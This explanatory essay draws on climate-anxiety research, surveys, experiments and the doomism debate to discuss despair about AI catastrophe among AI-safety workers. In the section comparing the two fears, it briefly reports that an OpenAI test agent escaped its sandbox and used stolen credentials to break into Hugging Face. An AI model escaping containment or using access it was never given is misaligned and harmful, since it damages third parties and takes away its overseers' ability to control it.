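# Climate anxiety research as a guide to coping with despair about AI

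## What climate anxiety is and why fear of AI is compared with it

Climate anxiety is distress about climate change and its expected consequences. It is also called eco-anxiety, though strictly that term also covers fears about other environmental damage. Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure climate anxiety, counted how many people report it, and disagreed about how much it harms them. Lately, a small number of people who feel fear, grief or despair about AI have turned to this research for help. They believe that advanced AI may soon kill or permanently disempower humanity. Psychologists have no established name for their state, and the plainest label is "AI-doom distress".

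Much of the writing about distress over AI doom appears on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Writers on both sites worry about existential risk (often "x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them work in AI safety, which includes research, policy work and campaigning to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Much of that work concerns "alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

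### A fear without a diagnosis

The word "eco-anxiety" is older than the research on it. Soron (2025), in *Eco-Anxiety Rising*, traces it to a passing mention in a 1990 newspaper article about water conservation in Maryland. It gained formal standing in 2017, when a report from the American Psychological Association defined it as "a chronic fear of environmental doom". But the DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, has no entry for eco-anxiety or climate anxiety. According to Soron, most participants in the debate regard the distress as a legitimate response to real dangers that becomes pathological only in its extreme forms. Some therapists go further and worry that treating it one patient at a time turns a healthy reaction into an illness.

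Kurth and Pihkala (2022), in *Eco-anxiety*, object to the 2017 definition because it is built around "chronic" fear. They argue that only a small share of people experience eco-anxiety at clinical or near-clinical levels, and that the definition treats those few as the model for everyone else. Their own account starts from ordinary anxiety. They use "practical anxiety" to mean the unease a person feels when facing a new or difficult choice. It alerts the person and pushes them to gather information and deliberate until they have some idea what to do. One example is the worry of someone who must reconcile an ageing mother's medical needs with her wish to stay out of a care home. Practical anxiety about climate change concerns questions such as whether to have a child, or whether to campaign when it takes time away from family. Kurth and Pihkala distinguish it from social anxiety, such as the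 fear of sounding preachy to colleagues, and from existential anxiety, the dread caused by the sheer size of the threat. One person may feel all three about the same question.

Kurth and Pihkala cite interviews by other researchers that show both good and bad outcomes. One interviewee said that environmental anxiety "drove me to study the subject more" and prompted them to act. Another couldn't concentrate after reading that insects were dying out faster than scientists had predicted, and felt only "more anxiety, more hopelessness". In Kurth and Pihkala's view, the outcome depends partly on whether people have support from others they trust and whether they have learned to interpret anxiety as a motivator.

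These quotations are testimony, and the experimental evidence is more limited. In one study that Kurth and Pihkala cite, people who felt strong anxiety after seeing an advertisement about electronic waste also reported that it made them think, and they viewed its message more favourably. A statistical model of their answers was consistent with anxiety prompting thought, which in turn shaped attitudes. This supports the idea of practical anxiety, but forming an opinion about an advertisement is different from coping with dread over several years.

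### How common it is

Any count depends on what the questionnaire includes, and an early and widely used one, the Climate Anxiety Scale, has items about crying and about feeling guilty for wasting energy. Kurth and Pihkala complain that this lumps sadness and guilt together with anxiety. Hogg, O'Brien and Stanley (2021), in *Feel alone in your eco-anxiety?*, describe a different scale with four parts:

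- feelings of anxiety and worry;
- rumination, meaning persistent thoughts that can keep a person awake;
- trouble with sleep, work, study or social life;
- anxiety about one's own impact on the planet.

They tested it on 334 Australians and 735 New Zealanders and found similar levels in both countries. Almost two-thirds of the Australians felt eco-anxiety at least "some of the time", which is a low threshold. People could score high on the scale independently of general depression, anxiety and stress, so it seems to measure something that the usual questionnaires miss.

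The best-known figures come from a much larger survey, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), published in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. A polling company questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries, without announcing the topic in advance. Of these, 59% said they were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily life. Three-quarters found the future frightening, and 39% were hesitant to have children. Just over half (56%) said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", ranging from 42% in Nigeria to 74% in India.

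The survey shows that gloomy thoughts about the climate are widespread among the young, but it is a poor guide to how ill anyone is. Hickman and colleagues wrote their own questions because no suitable standard ones existed, offered mostly yes-or-no answers, and did not measure mental health. Someone who answered yes to "humanity is doomed" might be a settled doomist, who believes that nobody can now prevent the catastrophe, or might be in a bad mood about politicians. The totals also weight each country equally regardless of population, so they do not describe the world's youth. The campaigning organisation Avaaz funded the survey and arranged the data collection but had no role in the analysis.

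Researchers who use clinical questionnaires find much lower rates of climate anxiety. *Climate Change Related Depression, Anxiety and Stress Symptoms Perceived by Medical Students* reports on students who said they worried about climate change and then filled in standard symptom scales, reworded to refer to it. Only 10% showed even low levels of climate-related anxiety, while 50% had raised anxiety on the ordinary version of the same scale.

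*Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025), a more recent survey of 249 climate researchers in Chile, shows the same gap within a single group. Asked directly, 47% said they felt distress about climate change frequently or every day. But the group's average on an adapted version of the Climate Anxiety Scale, which runs from 1 to 5, was 1.94. So many people worry about the climate, but far fewer have trouble sleeping or working because of it. The 45% in the youth survey probably includes both kinds of people.

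### Distress about AI

There is a survey of people in AI safety and similar work, but most of what is known about distress over AI doom comes from personal testimony. There is also a good deal of advice, which began to accumulate in April 2022. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had warned about AI for many years, posted on LessWrong that the institute was adopting a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The post was partly a joke, but its underlying argument was that humanity would probably not survive, and that readers should stop investing their emotions in survival and aim instead to die with dignity, which he called "something you can actually obtain".

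The compilation *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022; expanded April 2023) describes the emotional strategies that many members of the community then published. Some answered Yudkowsky directly. Jeffrey Ladish borrowed a phrase from card games and urged people to "play your outs", meaning to look for the few moves that could still win. A pair of posts by Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba leads to the broadly Stoic idea that people should judge themselves by whether they did their best, not by the outcome. The compilation also points readers to deliberate grieving, meditation, and eight named therapists.

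The enlarged edition lists nothing from climate psychology. Its closest reference to an earlier generation's fear of catastrophe is a C.S. Lewis passage on the atomic bomb, which a speaker read aloud at a community gathering in December 2022. Lewis advised people to let the bomb find them "doing sensible and human things". The youth survey had appeared more than a year before the enlarged edition, and climate anxiety research offered at least a vocabulary for what these writers were describing.

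Climate anxiety and fear of AI can both include anxiety about one's own contribution to the damage. This is one of the four parts of the scale that Hogg and colleagues describe. A similar anxiety appears in a reply to the compilation, which recommends posts on "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person should hold themselves answerable for whether the whole problem gets solved. One reader replied that trying to live this way had gone badly, and that they had come to feel personally responsible for the possible destruction of the world, for instance by starting conversations that might speed up AI development.

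A psychotherapist who treats effective altruists told a 2024 London workshop for people working on existential risk that these clients complained mainly of overwhelm and chronic stress, hopelessness and burnout, and loneliness. Their work involves grim scenarios and high stakes, with little feedback to show whether it helps. Other people may see them as doomers. Some details of the work are confidential, and some workers keep the rest to themselves to avoid frightening their families. She said she seldom saw the aimlessness common among her other clients, because the work gives people a strong purpose. This is one clinician's experience, and people who seek therapy are not a representative sample of the field.

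### The comparison

The fullest case for comparing fear of AI with climate anxiety comes from an August 2026 EA Forum post by a coach whose clients work in AI safety. People kept telling the coach that they could not discuss how the work felt with anyone outside the field, mainly because their friends lacked the background rather than because they disagreed. When they tried to talk about feeling anxious, the conversation either turned into twenty minutes on alignment and how soon powerful AI might arrive, or ended at once with reassurance that somebody must have the matter under control.

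In July 2026 an OpenAI test agent escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For people who already worried about containment, this turned a hypothetical danger into a practical one, although the coach does not treat it as proof of the strongest claims about AI risk. Yet the people around them hardly mention it, and public figures may even mock the concern. US Vice President JD Vance, for example, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The coach suggests that people with climate anxiety have met the same mixture of alarming news and social indifference.

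Therapy ought to offer a way out, but it depends on the client being able to explain the situation fairly quickly, and explaining frontier AI may take up most of a session. The coach therefore thinks there are too few helpers who already understand the subject, a problem that another campaign urging people to seek help would not solve. In the post, the coach acknowledges having a professional interest in this conclusion and knowing of no study of the question in AI safety. The coach also admits to arguing more by analogy than from data, and says they may be generalising from people who had already chosen to talk.

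Climate research allows a partial check, and it best supports the point about dismissal. Among the young people in the ten-country survey who talked to others about climate change, 48% said that someone had ignored or dismissed them. Hickman and colleagues also found that respondents who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about the future than equally worried respondents who did not. The correlation was moderate (0.32), and it cannot show which came first.

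The parallel between climate anxiety and fear of AI is looser when it comes to therapists. Soron cites press reports of clinicians who felt unequipped to help patients in despair about the planet, and of patients who were told they were overreacting. Those patients met disbelief, whereas the coach's clients mostly describe a lack of knowledge, which a well-informed friend or a short reading list might partly remedy.

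The claim that distress grows as evidence accumulates has the weakest support. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) covers research on climate scientists, the people most exposed to bad news about the climate. In one survey of 92 scientists from the UN's climate panel, 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress, but only 21% felt it often. In another project, climate scientists wrote letters about their feelings, and those who wrote a second time mentioned fear, anger and hope more often than before, although less of the hope rested on specific signs of progress. In Chile, by contrast, Sapiains and colleagues found that researchers with more than ten years in the field were less anxious than those with under two. They questioned everyone only once, so the gap may reflect a difference between generations, or people who could not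 bear the work may have left.

### Pre-traumatic stress

The coach also suggests that the distress in AI safety resembles pre-traumatic stress more than ordinary burnout. Pre-traumatic stress means having stress reactions like those that follow a trauma, but about an event expected in the future. The coach says the term began with a study of soldiers and that others later applied it to climate scientists.

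In *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan*, Berntsen and Rubin (2015) measured future-oriented versions of the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted images of things that might happen, avoidance of reminders, and heightened arousal. Their checklist has 20 items, each scored from 0 to 4. According to Aarhus University's *New methods in the fight against post-traumatic stress disorder*, 218 Danish soldiers answered questions just before a six-month deployment, during it, and twice afterwards. Soldiers with higher scores before they left had more PTSD symptoms during and after the deployment, even after Berntsen and Rubin adjusted for existing PTSD symptoms and combat exposure.

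The climate usage has a separate origin. The psychiatrist Lise Van Susteren, who later co-authored the ten-country youth survey, coined "pre-traumatic stress disorder" for the anguish of preparing for the worst before it happens. In October 2014, eleven months before the journal issue that carried the soldier study, *pre traumatic stress syndrome climate trauma survival tips* (Curry, 2014) reproduced a passage that applies Van Susteren's term to climate scientists. Van Susteren was drawing on what she saw as a clinician. She told Myers (2017), in *Climate Change and Mental Health*, that many people already suffered from the condition but that "there are no studies yet". An opinion piece in the BMJ later connected the two usages by linking to the soldier study in support of the idea that fear of future climate harm can itself cause trauma.

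Calabria and Marks list several studies of climate scientists, but none used the soldiers' checklist or any other measure of pre-traumatic stress, and the Chilean survey measured climate anxiety and general anxiety instead. The medical students completed a trauma questionnaire adapted to climate change, and none scored high enough to suggest a traumatic burden, though none had lived through a climate disaster. *Is Climate-Related Pre-Traumatic Stress Syndrome a Real Condition?* (Kaplan, 2020) defends the idea as useful but allows that narrow scientific methods might not verify it.

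For now, pre-traumatic stress is only a description that some people distressed about AI doom may recognise in themselves. Researchers could already give the checklist to AI safety workers and learn how many have intrusive images of the future. Repeating what made the soldier study persuasive would be harder, because Berntsen and Rubin could question the soldiers again when they came home from the event they had feared.

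## Whether warnings of doom move people to act or to give up

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether the grimmest warnings move people to act or make them give up. People who worry about AI now have the same argument, sometimes with the climate debate in mind.

### Possible, likely, unavoidable

Doomism is the belief that catastrophe is unavoidable. People often confuse it with the milder beliefs that catastrophe is possible or likely. Someone who gives humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving advanced AI is very pessimistic but still has a reason to try to improve the odds. Even Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" falls short of doomism, because he measured dignity by how much people improved humanity's chances.

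Surveys suggest that far more people expect climate action to fall short than think it is pointless. According to Pew Research Center, about six in ten Americans in 2026 expected the world's countries to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats the share had risen from 51% in 2022 to 69%. These people may well think that governments could do better. Ross, in *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, reports a 2025 survey of 1,431 Canadians in which only 11–12% held the doomist view that climate action no longer mattered. Respondents guessed that 42% of Canadians held it. Doomism was more common among heavy users of social media, which may help explain why people overestimate it.

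Disputes about what is unavoidable often mix physical limits with political ones. Higgins (2022) observes in *Climate Pessimism and Human Nature* that some people say the world could technically keep warming below two degrees, while others reply that no plausible politics would allow it, and the two sides talk past each other. The novelist Jonathan Franzen, for example, was judging human nature when he wrote that he could run "ten thousand scenarios" in his head without seeing the two-degree target met. Though a doomist about the target, he still saw a strong practical and ethical case for cutting emissions.

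### The case against doomism

The climate scientist Michael Mann is doomism's best-known critic. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is not too late to prevent the worst.
2. People who believe that it is too late stop acting.
3. So spreading that belief does harm.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Forget ‘doomers.’ Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), Michael Mann says that the science does not justify doomism, which "potentially leads us down a path of inaction". His scientific argument, given in *Fighting the Climate Disinformation Wars with Dr. Michael Mann*, is that temperatures will stop rising once people stop burning fossil fuels. There is therefore always some further warming left to prevent.

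Mann made a stronger claim in his 2021 book, quoted by Higgins, that doomism "arguably poses a greater threat to climate action than outright denial". He explained in an interview with the University of Pennsylvania that deniers were never going to campaign for the climate, but doomism can sideline people who would have led the campaign. He thinks some bad actors encourage doomism for that reason.

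Stuart (2025) makes much the same case in *I have no future* and adds that doomism harms mental health. Stuart proposes four messages to counter it: doomism misreads the science, limiting warming can still save a great deal, far more people support climate action than most of us think, and the crisis could speed up a move to a fairer system.

The premise about inaction is a claim about psychology, and here even Mann says "potentially".

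### What the experiments found

The largest relevant experiment is in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. Participants then reported their beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share a climate fact on social media. They could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

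| Outcome | Effect of the negative message | Most effective exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | None on average | Making climate change feel closer (+2.3%) |
| Support for climate policy | None on average; a fall among people with low to moderate belief | Writing a letter to a future generation (+2.6%) |
| Willingness to share information | +12.1% | The negative message |
| Tree planting | A fall | None beat the control group |

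Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* concludes that gloom gets people to spread the word but can also make individual effort seem futile. Word also spread in Canada after the environmentalist David Suzuki declared the climate fight lost in July 2025. Ross found that 54% of those who came across the headline discussed it with people around them, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

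The fall in tree planting is weaker evidence against doom messages than it looks. Three other exercises also appeared to reduce planting, including the letter to a future generation and an appeal to work together, neither of which is gloomy. The exercises that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other exercises now seemed to increase planting. The negative message was also about how bad climate change could be, so it tested the effect of fear, which people can feel without believing that it is too late.

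Fear did better in a later American experiment. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), which Mann co-authored, tested 17 exercises on 7,624 adults. The exercise that most increased people's intentions to act asked them to imagine living through a bad future that the world had failed to prevent. It also made them angrier and more afraid. Imagining a good future brought about by climate action did not measurably increase intentions. The study recorded only what people said they would do, which is easier than doing it. Still, the result suggests that a frightening picture can motivate people when they understand that the outcome is preventable.

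In the newest study, *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed that included doom headlines. People who found those headlines more manipulative also reported weaker intentions to cut their own emissions, and O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that climate communicators should reconsider using doom to mobilise people. But this is only a correlation. Right-leaning participants found climate headlines of every kind more manipulative, so a general distrust of climate news might explain both the ratings and the weaker intentions. The experiment also provides some evidence against a causal link. Half the participants first watched a video about emotional manipulation, which raised their average manipulativeness rating for the doom headlines from 4.40 to 5.34 on a seven-point scale. If feeling manipulated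 weakened people's intentions, this group's should have been weaker, but they were as strong as the other participants'.

None of these researchers compared people who had been told that it was too late with people who had not. The evidence on doomism itself comes from surveys and is mixed. Among more than 50,000 respondents in 48 countries, those who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or be willing to pay to address it. That fits Mann's argument, though people who don't want to pay also have a motive to decide that paying is useless. In *From eco-consciousness to apathy* (2025), a survey of 566 American students, scores on a "doom" scale had almost no correlation with active engagement with the problem (0.06) or with apathy (−0.07). The scale combines the belief that destruction is unavoidable with feelings of being overwhelmed, so it doesn't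 measure doomism alone.

Too much optimism may also discourage action. Kube, Huhn and Menzel (2025), in *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, followed 407 people and found that those who took in good climate news more readily than bad reported less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later.

### In defence of pessimism

Some pessimists do act. Higgins separates quietists such as Franzen, who write mainly about how to accept what is coming, from activists such as Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion. Philosophers and political theorists have also defended pessimism itself.

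In *Eco-Miserabilism and Radical Hope*, Thaler (2023) uses "eco-miserabilism" to mean the view that it is already too late to save human civilisation. Thaler's main example is the essayist Roy Scranton, who wrote that "this civilization is already dead" and that people should get on with adapting. Thaler argues that such writers have abandoned optimism but kept what the philosopher Jonathan Lear called radical hope, a trust that something good will emerge even though nobody can yet describe it. Lear's model was Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow Nation, who kept that trust while his people's way of life collapsed. On Thaler's reading, pronouncing civilisation dead is a way to clear away false promises, above all that some invention will rescue the present order.

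The activist writer Andreas Malm objects that eco-miserabilism is a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people who think it is too late to cut emissions will not cut them. Thaler concedes much of this, accepting that withdrawing from activism helps those who want business as usual, that every fraction of a degree still matters, and that radical hope does not necessarily bring people together in a movement. Thaler answers the charge that eco-miserabilist writers have no hope, but leaves Mann's complaint about inaction largely unanswered.

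Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* asks instead whether despair fits the facts. Anger at an injustice can be fitting even when it is counterproductive. Nguyen argues that despair fits a situation that undermines people's power to act, and that climate change does this because its causes and effects are spread across continents and centuries and it overwhelms the institutions meant to deal with it. A person can feel such despair while accepting that their own actions make some difference, so it need not involve doomism. Nguyen also thinks that telling people to stay hopeful burdens them unfairly. For instance, a climate scientist who feels desperate may have to hide it so that politicians keep listening. Nguyen allows that the urgency of the crisis might justify putting effectiveness first, but wants an argument for doing so.

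Nguyen also argues that despair does not always make people passive, citing the Warsaw Ghetto fighters, who resisted with no prospect of victory. The example is weaker than it looks, because Nguyen can only suspect that some of them acted from despair rather than a kind of hope, and because people facing imminent murder are a poor guide to how a newspaper reader will respond to a forecast.

In *Hope vs Hopium*, Gottlieb worries more about how the demand for hope affects public debate. Reporters and scientists soften their language to avoid frightening the public, and they pair each alarming finding with an assurance of progress that the facts may not support. Gottlieb calls this paternalism and warns that it strengthens the case of populists who already regard climate policy as undemocratic. He also sees little evidence that doomism is a serious political obstacle, and thinks that accusing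 people of it mostly serves to silence those who blame capitalism for the crisis. Ross's figure of 11–12% gives him some support, although a small group could still matter if it included many would-be organisers.

### The same dispute about AI

On the EA Forum, the user tcelferact complained that posts about AI were starting to read like the worst climate reporting, in which anxious people seem to relieve their own stress by passing it on. Tcelferact found titles such as "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky" hard to bear and visited the forum less because of them. Without asking anyone to censor a realistic assessment, tcelferact wanted authors to consider what readers should do with the information, and to have a good answer. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* was harrowing, but it passed this test because it called for support for particular policies.

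One commenter replied that they cared more about the "epistemic climate" than the emotional one, meaning that a forum should above all help its readers learn what is true. Another suggested labels that would let overwhelmed readers hide pessimistic posts. tcelferact also put truth first, objecting that there was something wrong with filtering out only the bad news.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller agreed that authors should think about the emotions they arouse, but he wanted them to arouse anger and moral outrage. He argued that despair and resignation leave people waiting passively for disaster, whereas outrage unites them against a threat. He admitted that outrage also feeds tribalism, can lead to violence and hinders objective analysis. He argued from human evolution and cited no studies. The experiment by Sinclair and colleagues gives him modest support, since the two exercises that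 most strengthened people's intentions also made them angrier. tcelferact did not object to outrage as long as the author also said what to do.

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), by a climate campaigner who now follows AI, describes how climate advocates spent years on better graphs, expert consensus and technical terms because they believed that people who had the facts would press governments to act. They also relied on fear, which led to "a lot of denial and helplessness". The campaigner suspects that AI safety advocates are repeating the mistake when they lead with bioweapons and coups, and cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 64% of respondents worried about job loss and only 27% about misaligned AI.

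This is the testimony of an experienced practitioner, and the 63-country experiment supports only part of it. The negative message reduced policy support among people who were unsure about climate change, but it did not reduce belief on average. The advice to start from everyday concerns also has a drawback for anyone whose main fear is extinction, because talking about jobs may win a larger audience without warning it of that risk.

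### What to say and how to say it

If Mann is right that it is not too late, climate doomism is false, and nobody should assert it even if it would motivate people to act. The same standard rules out false comfort. *On positivity given x risks*, an EA Forum post, comes close to breaching it by recommending a more positive interpretation of the facts. It argues that this makes people better at solving problems and more persuasive. Writers can adopt a cheerful tone to raise morale, but they should not choose their interpretation of the evidence for that purpose.

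The claim that doomism stops people from acting is mainly relevant to how to talk about risk. Suppose a researcher honestly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. Evidence that hopeless messages discourage people doesn't affect whether that estimate is right, but it does give the researcher a reason to mention the other 20%, explain what could increase it, and make sure the headline doesn't replace "likely" with "unavoidable". tcelferact's request also concerns how to talk about risk, so it would conflict with the demand for truth only if authors held back bad news whenever they had no action to recommend.

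Malm's self-fulfilling prophecy is the only case in which a forecast's effect on listeners could be a reason not to voice it at all. If enough capable people heard that the cause was lost and left, their leaving could make the forecast true. But keeping quiet for that reason would require much better evidence than anyone has so far that hearing such a forecast makes people leave. Readers who learned that writers were suppressing bad news to protect morale would also have no reason to believe the good news.

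## Hope, action and burnout: what climate activists advise

Climate activists have worked for years on how to live with an honest warning, and at least one has shared the lessons directly with people who fear AI.

A reader commented on the LessWrong post "Death with Dignity" that it had brought them to tears. They guessed that thoughts of doom badly hurt between 10% and 40% of AI researchers, but suspected that good guidance would be so hard to work out that it wasn't worth much effort. A member of Scientist Rebellion, a network of scientists who use civil disobedience to press for climate action, replied that climate activists had already worked out much of that guidance.

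### The advice from Scientist Rebellion

The commenter described members going to jail, being sued and facing police violence while the climate kept getting worse. Some became so depressed, even suicidal, that they could no longer act, and activists came to see this as a main threat to their work. They set up task forces, events, videos and training to deal with it. The commenter advised treating mental health as a resource that a movement depends on and a problem that it can solve, and listed questions for activists to ask themselves:

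- Of the things that need doing, which would make a difference and also be the most rewarding and sustainable for you?
- What distinguishes the actions that energised you from those that harmed you, and can you arrange your work accordingly?
- How would your activism have to change for you to keep it up effectively for at least another decade?
- What can you do to keep other people in the movement from giving up?

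Most advice about burnout concerns rest, but these questions are mainly about which work to choose.

The commenter said that burnout had fallen and that the effort "is working", but gave no figures for how many people burned out or left before and after the change. Those whom the training failed may also have left before they could report it.

The commenter also claimed that the kind of hope that drives action does not require optimism or even benefit from it, and recommended two books, *Hope in the Dark* and *Active Hope*.

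### Hope without optimism

Hope without optimism means being committed to a good outcome whether or not you think it likely. Rebecca Solnit defends a version of it in *Hope in the Dark* (2004), which she wrote for activists who had failed to stop the invasion of Iraq. She argues that optimists and pessimists both think they know how things will turn out, so both have an excuse to do nothing. She bases hope on the fact that nobody knows, which leaves room to act. As evidence, she points out that past campaigns often succeeded years late or had effects their organisers never expected.

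*Active Hope* (2012), by the environmental activist Joanna Macy and the physician Chris Johnstone, turns the idea into a method. They treat hope as something a person does, in three steps:

1. Take a clear view of reality.
2. Identify what you hope for, meaning the direction in which you would like things to move.
3. Take steps in that direction.

None of the steps requires people to estimate their chance of success. The book places them within a longer cycle from Macy's workshops, in which people begin with gratitude, acknowledge their pain for the world, look at their situation afresh and then choose what to do. This hope is more definite than the radical hope that Thaler found in eco-miserabilist writers, because it requires people to name what they want.

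Suppose a software engineer puts the chance that humanity survives advanced AI at 10% and has ten free hours this month. She states her estimate without softening it, then asks what makes up the 10%. She concludes that most of it comes from scenarios where governments agree to slow AI development, so she hopes for that agreement. She could spend her ten hours reading more forecasts or helping a local group prepare to brief a legislator. The reading might move her estimate to 8% or 12%, but neither figure would change what she ought to do next, so she helps with the briefing.

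Her pessimism lowers how much she can expect to achieve. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If a whole movement doubled those odds, the chance of survival would rise to about 18%, a gain of 8 percentage points. From 50%, the same doubling would bring it to 67%, a gain of 17 points. Her own share of either gain would be tiny. But if her options all help in the same scenarios, the lower starting point doesn't change which is best. The questions from Scientist Rebellion can then help her choose between options of similar value, since she is more likely to keep doing work she finds rewarding.

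She can't use the method to find out whether the briefing will help, and she may reasonably decide to spend the ten hours with her family. The method is also less useful to a doomist, who believes no step leads towards survival. Doomists could still act from principle or hope for something smaller than survival.

Jeffrey Ladish took a similar position in the AI debate. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he provisionally accepted Yudkowsky's aim of improving humanity's odds but found the talk of dying demotivating. He added that not everyone has the same mental setup, a caveat that applies to all advice of this kind.

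### Whether action relieves distress

Many activists believe action also makes them feel better. In *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in Northern California, 57% agreed that addressing climate change or environmental damage helped them cope with their distress. These students' actions were mostly personal, such as refusing to buy certain products, and only a quarter of the students had joined a climate protest.

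Yet people who act on climate change tend to be more distressed about it than people who don't. *What is ‘climate anxiety’?* (Dunne, 2025) describes a meta-analysis, led by the psychologist Clara Kühner, of 94 studies covering about 170,000 people in 27 countries. People with more climate anxiety reported lower wellbeing, but they also did more to save energy, took part in more activism and supported climate policy more. An earlier paper, *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (2024), combined 25 studies and found a correlation of about −0.30, so differences in climate anxiety would account for roughly 9% of the differences in wellbeing.

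Kühner's team included only correlational studies, which cannot show causation. Anxiety may prompt people to act, which is the idea behind practical anxiety. Activism may also make people more anxious, because it keeps exposing them to bad news. Or a third factor, such as knowing a lot about the climate, may produce both. It is more useful to compare people who are equally worried but differ in how much they do.

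Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, made that comparison among 284 American students aged 18 to 35. They measured climate anxiety, symptoms of depression and general anxiety, individual action such as recycling, and collective action such as protesting or organising a petition. Among students who did little collective action, each extra point on a five-point scale of climate-related rumination, sleeplessness and crying was associated with 3.3 more points on a 0-to-24 scale of depressive symptoms. Among those who did a lot, it was associated with only 0.9 more points, too little to distinguish from zero. The link was not weaker among students who took more individual action.

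This result is weak evidence that activism protects mental health, though it is often cited as such. Schwartz and colleagues ran eight tests of whether action weakened the link between climate anxiety and symptoms, and only this one was statistically significant (p = 0.037). If the tests had been independent and action had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would have been about one in three. The effect explained an extra 1.3% of the variation in depressive symptoms. Collective action had no measurable effect on the link between climate anxiety and general anxiety, and activists were on average no less depressed than other students. A "high" level of activism was only about the middle of the scale, so the study provides little evidence about people who campaign full-time.

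The students answered only once, so causation could run the other way. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people in poor mental health may be less able to take part in collective action. One highly distressed student wanted to join a climate group but found it too hard to meet people during the pandemic.

### Following activists for a year

Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action*, questioned the same people three times over a year. They recruited 151 environmental activists and volunteers in Britain, aged 16 to 35, and 90 other young people for comparison. The table shows how the activists and volunteers differed from the comparison group, adjusted for age, income and other background factors. The later columns also adjust for each person's starting score. Each row uses its own scale, so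 the sizes of the differences can't be compared between rows.

| Measure | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +1.9 | +5.6 | +2.2 |
| General psychological distress | No clear difference | −3.7 | No clear difference |
| Social connectedness | No clear difference | +6.4 | No clear difference |
| Hope about the climate | No clear difference | +11.1 | No clear difference |
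| Distress about the climate | No clear difference | +5.4 | No clear difference |
| Effect of that distress on daily life | +2.7 | No clear difference | −5.5 |

After six months the activists and practical volunteers were doing better in general, but the activists, unlike the volunteers, had become more distressed about the climate. By the end of the year that increase had subsided, and climate change was interfering less with both groups' daily lives. But most of the other benefits had faded, and the remaining gain in wellbeing was only just statistically significant.

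Thompson and colleagues examined how action might reduce climate distress, but found that people who gained more hope and social connection over the year tended to have more distress at the end of it. Other research is divided. A review of studies of young people, *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, found three that linked hope or a sense of agency to more anxiety, and two that linked pessimism or low confidence to more anxiety. Hopeful people may have more reason to worry because they think the outcome is still open.

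This is better evidence than a single survey, but it can't show what happens when someone takes up activism, because the activists had already started. Only 127 of the 241 participants completed the final survey. The six-month survey took place during the hottest year on record worldwide, while some British activists faced long prison sentences. These conditions could explain the temporary rise in distress.

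A longer study, which followed people over 21 years, found that long-term activists had better mental health than people who worried about the same threat but stayed passive. This is some further evidence that activism helps, though here too, healthier people may have found it easier to remain activists.

### When activism exhausts people

Interviews with activists help explain why the survey results differ. *Climate Activism and Coping With Eco-Emotions* (Eklöf, Vestergren and Klöckner, 2026) analysed interviews with 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion in Sweden. It used a model by Pihkala in which people need to combine action, emotional engagement such as grieving, and a healthy amount of distance and self-care.

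Members often valued the company as much as the action. Meetings opened and closed with each person sharing a thought or feeling, and one activist said being among people who understood kept them from feeling "crazy". Some who left missed this and went back to avoiding the subject. Others had found the sharing tiresome. One former member complained that people might spend 15 minutes of a meeting on their feelings, and another had joined to work out how social movements could save the planet, not for therapy.

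Activism stopped helping members when it no longer seemed worthwhile. Some were discouraged by internal conflicts. Another stopped believing in civil disobedience itself after the pandemic ended their working group's meetings.

Others burned out even though the group reminded them at every meeting not to take on too much. They blamed a strong sense of duty, guilt, perfectionism or an inability to do anything halfway. Eklöf and colleagues conclude that the group's norms were not enough to restrain people with these traits. Interviews with 26 volunteers from one movement can't show how common these experiences are, and the interviewer asked no specific questions about coping. But the accounts show that people can burn out even in a group with a culture of self-care, which the Scientist Rebellion member recommends.

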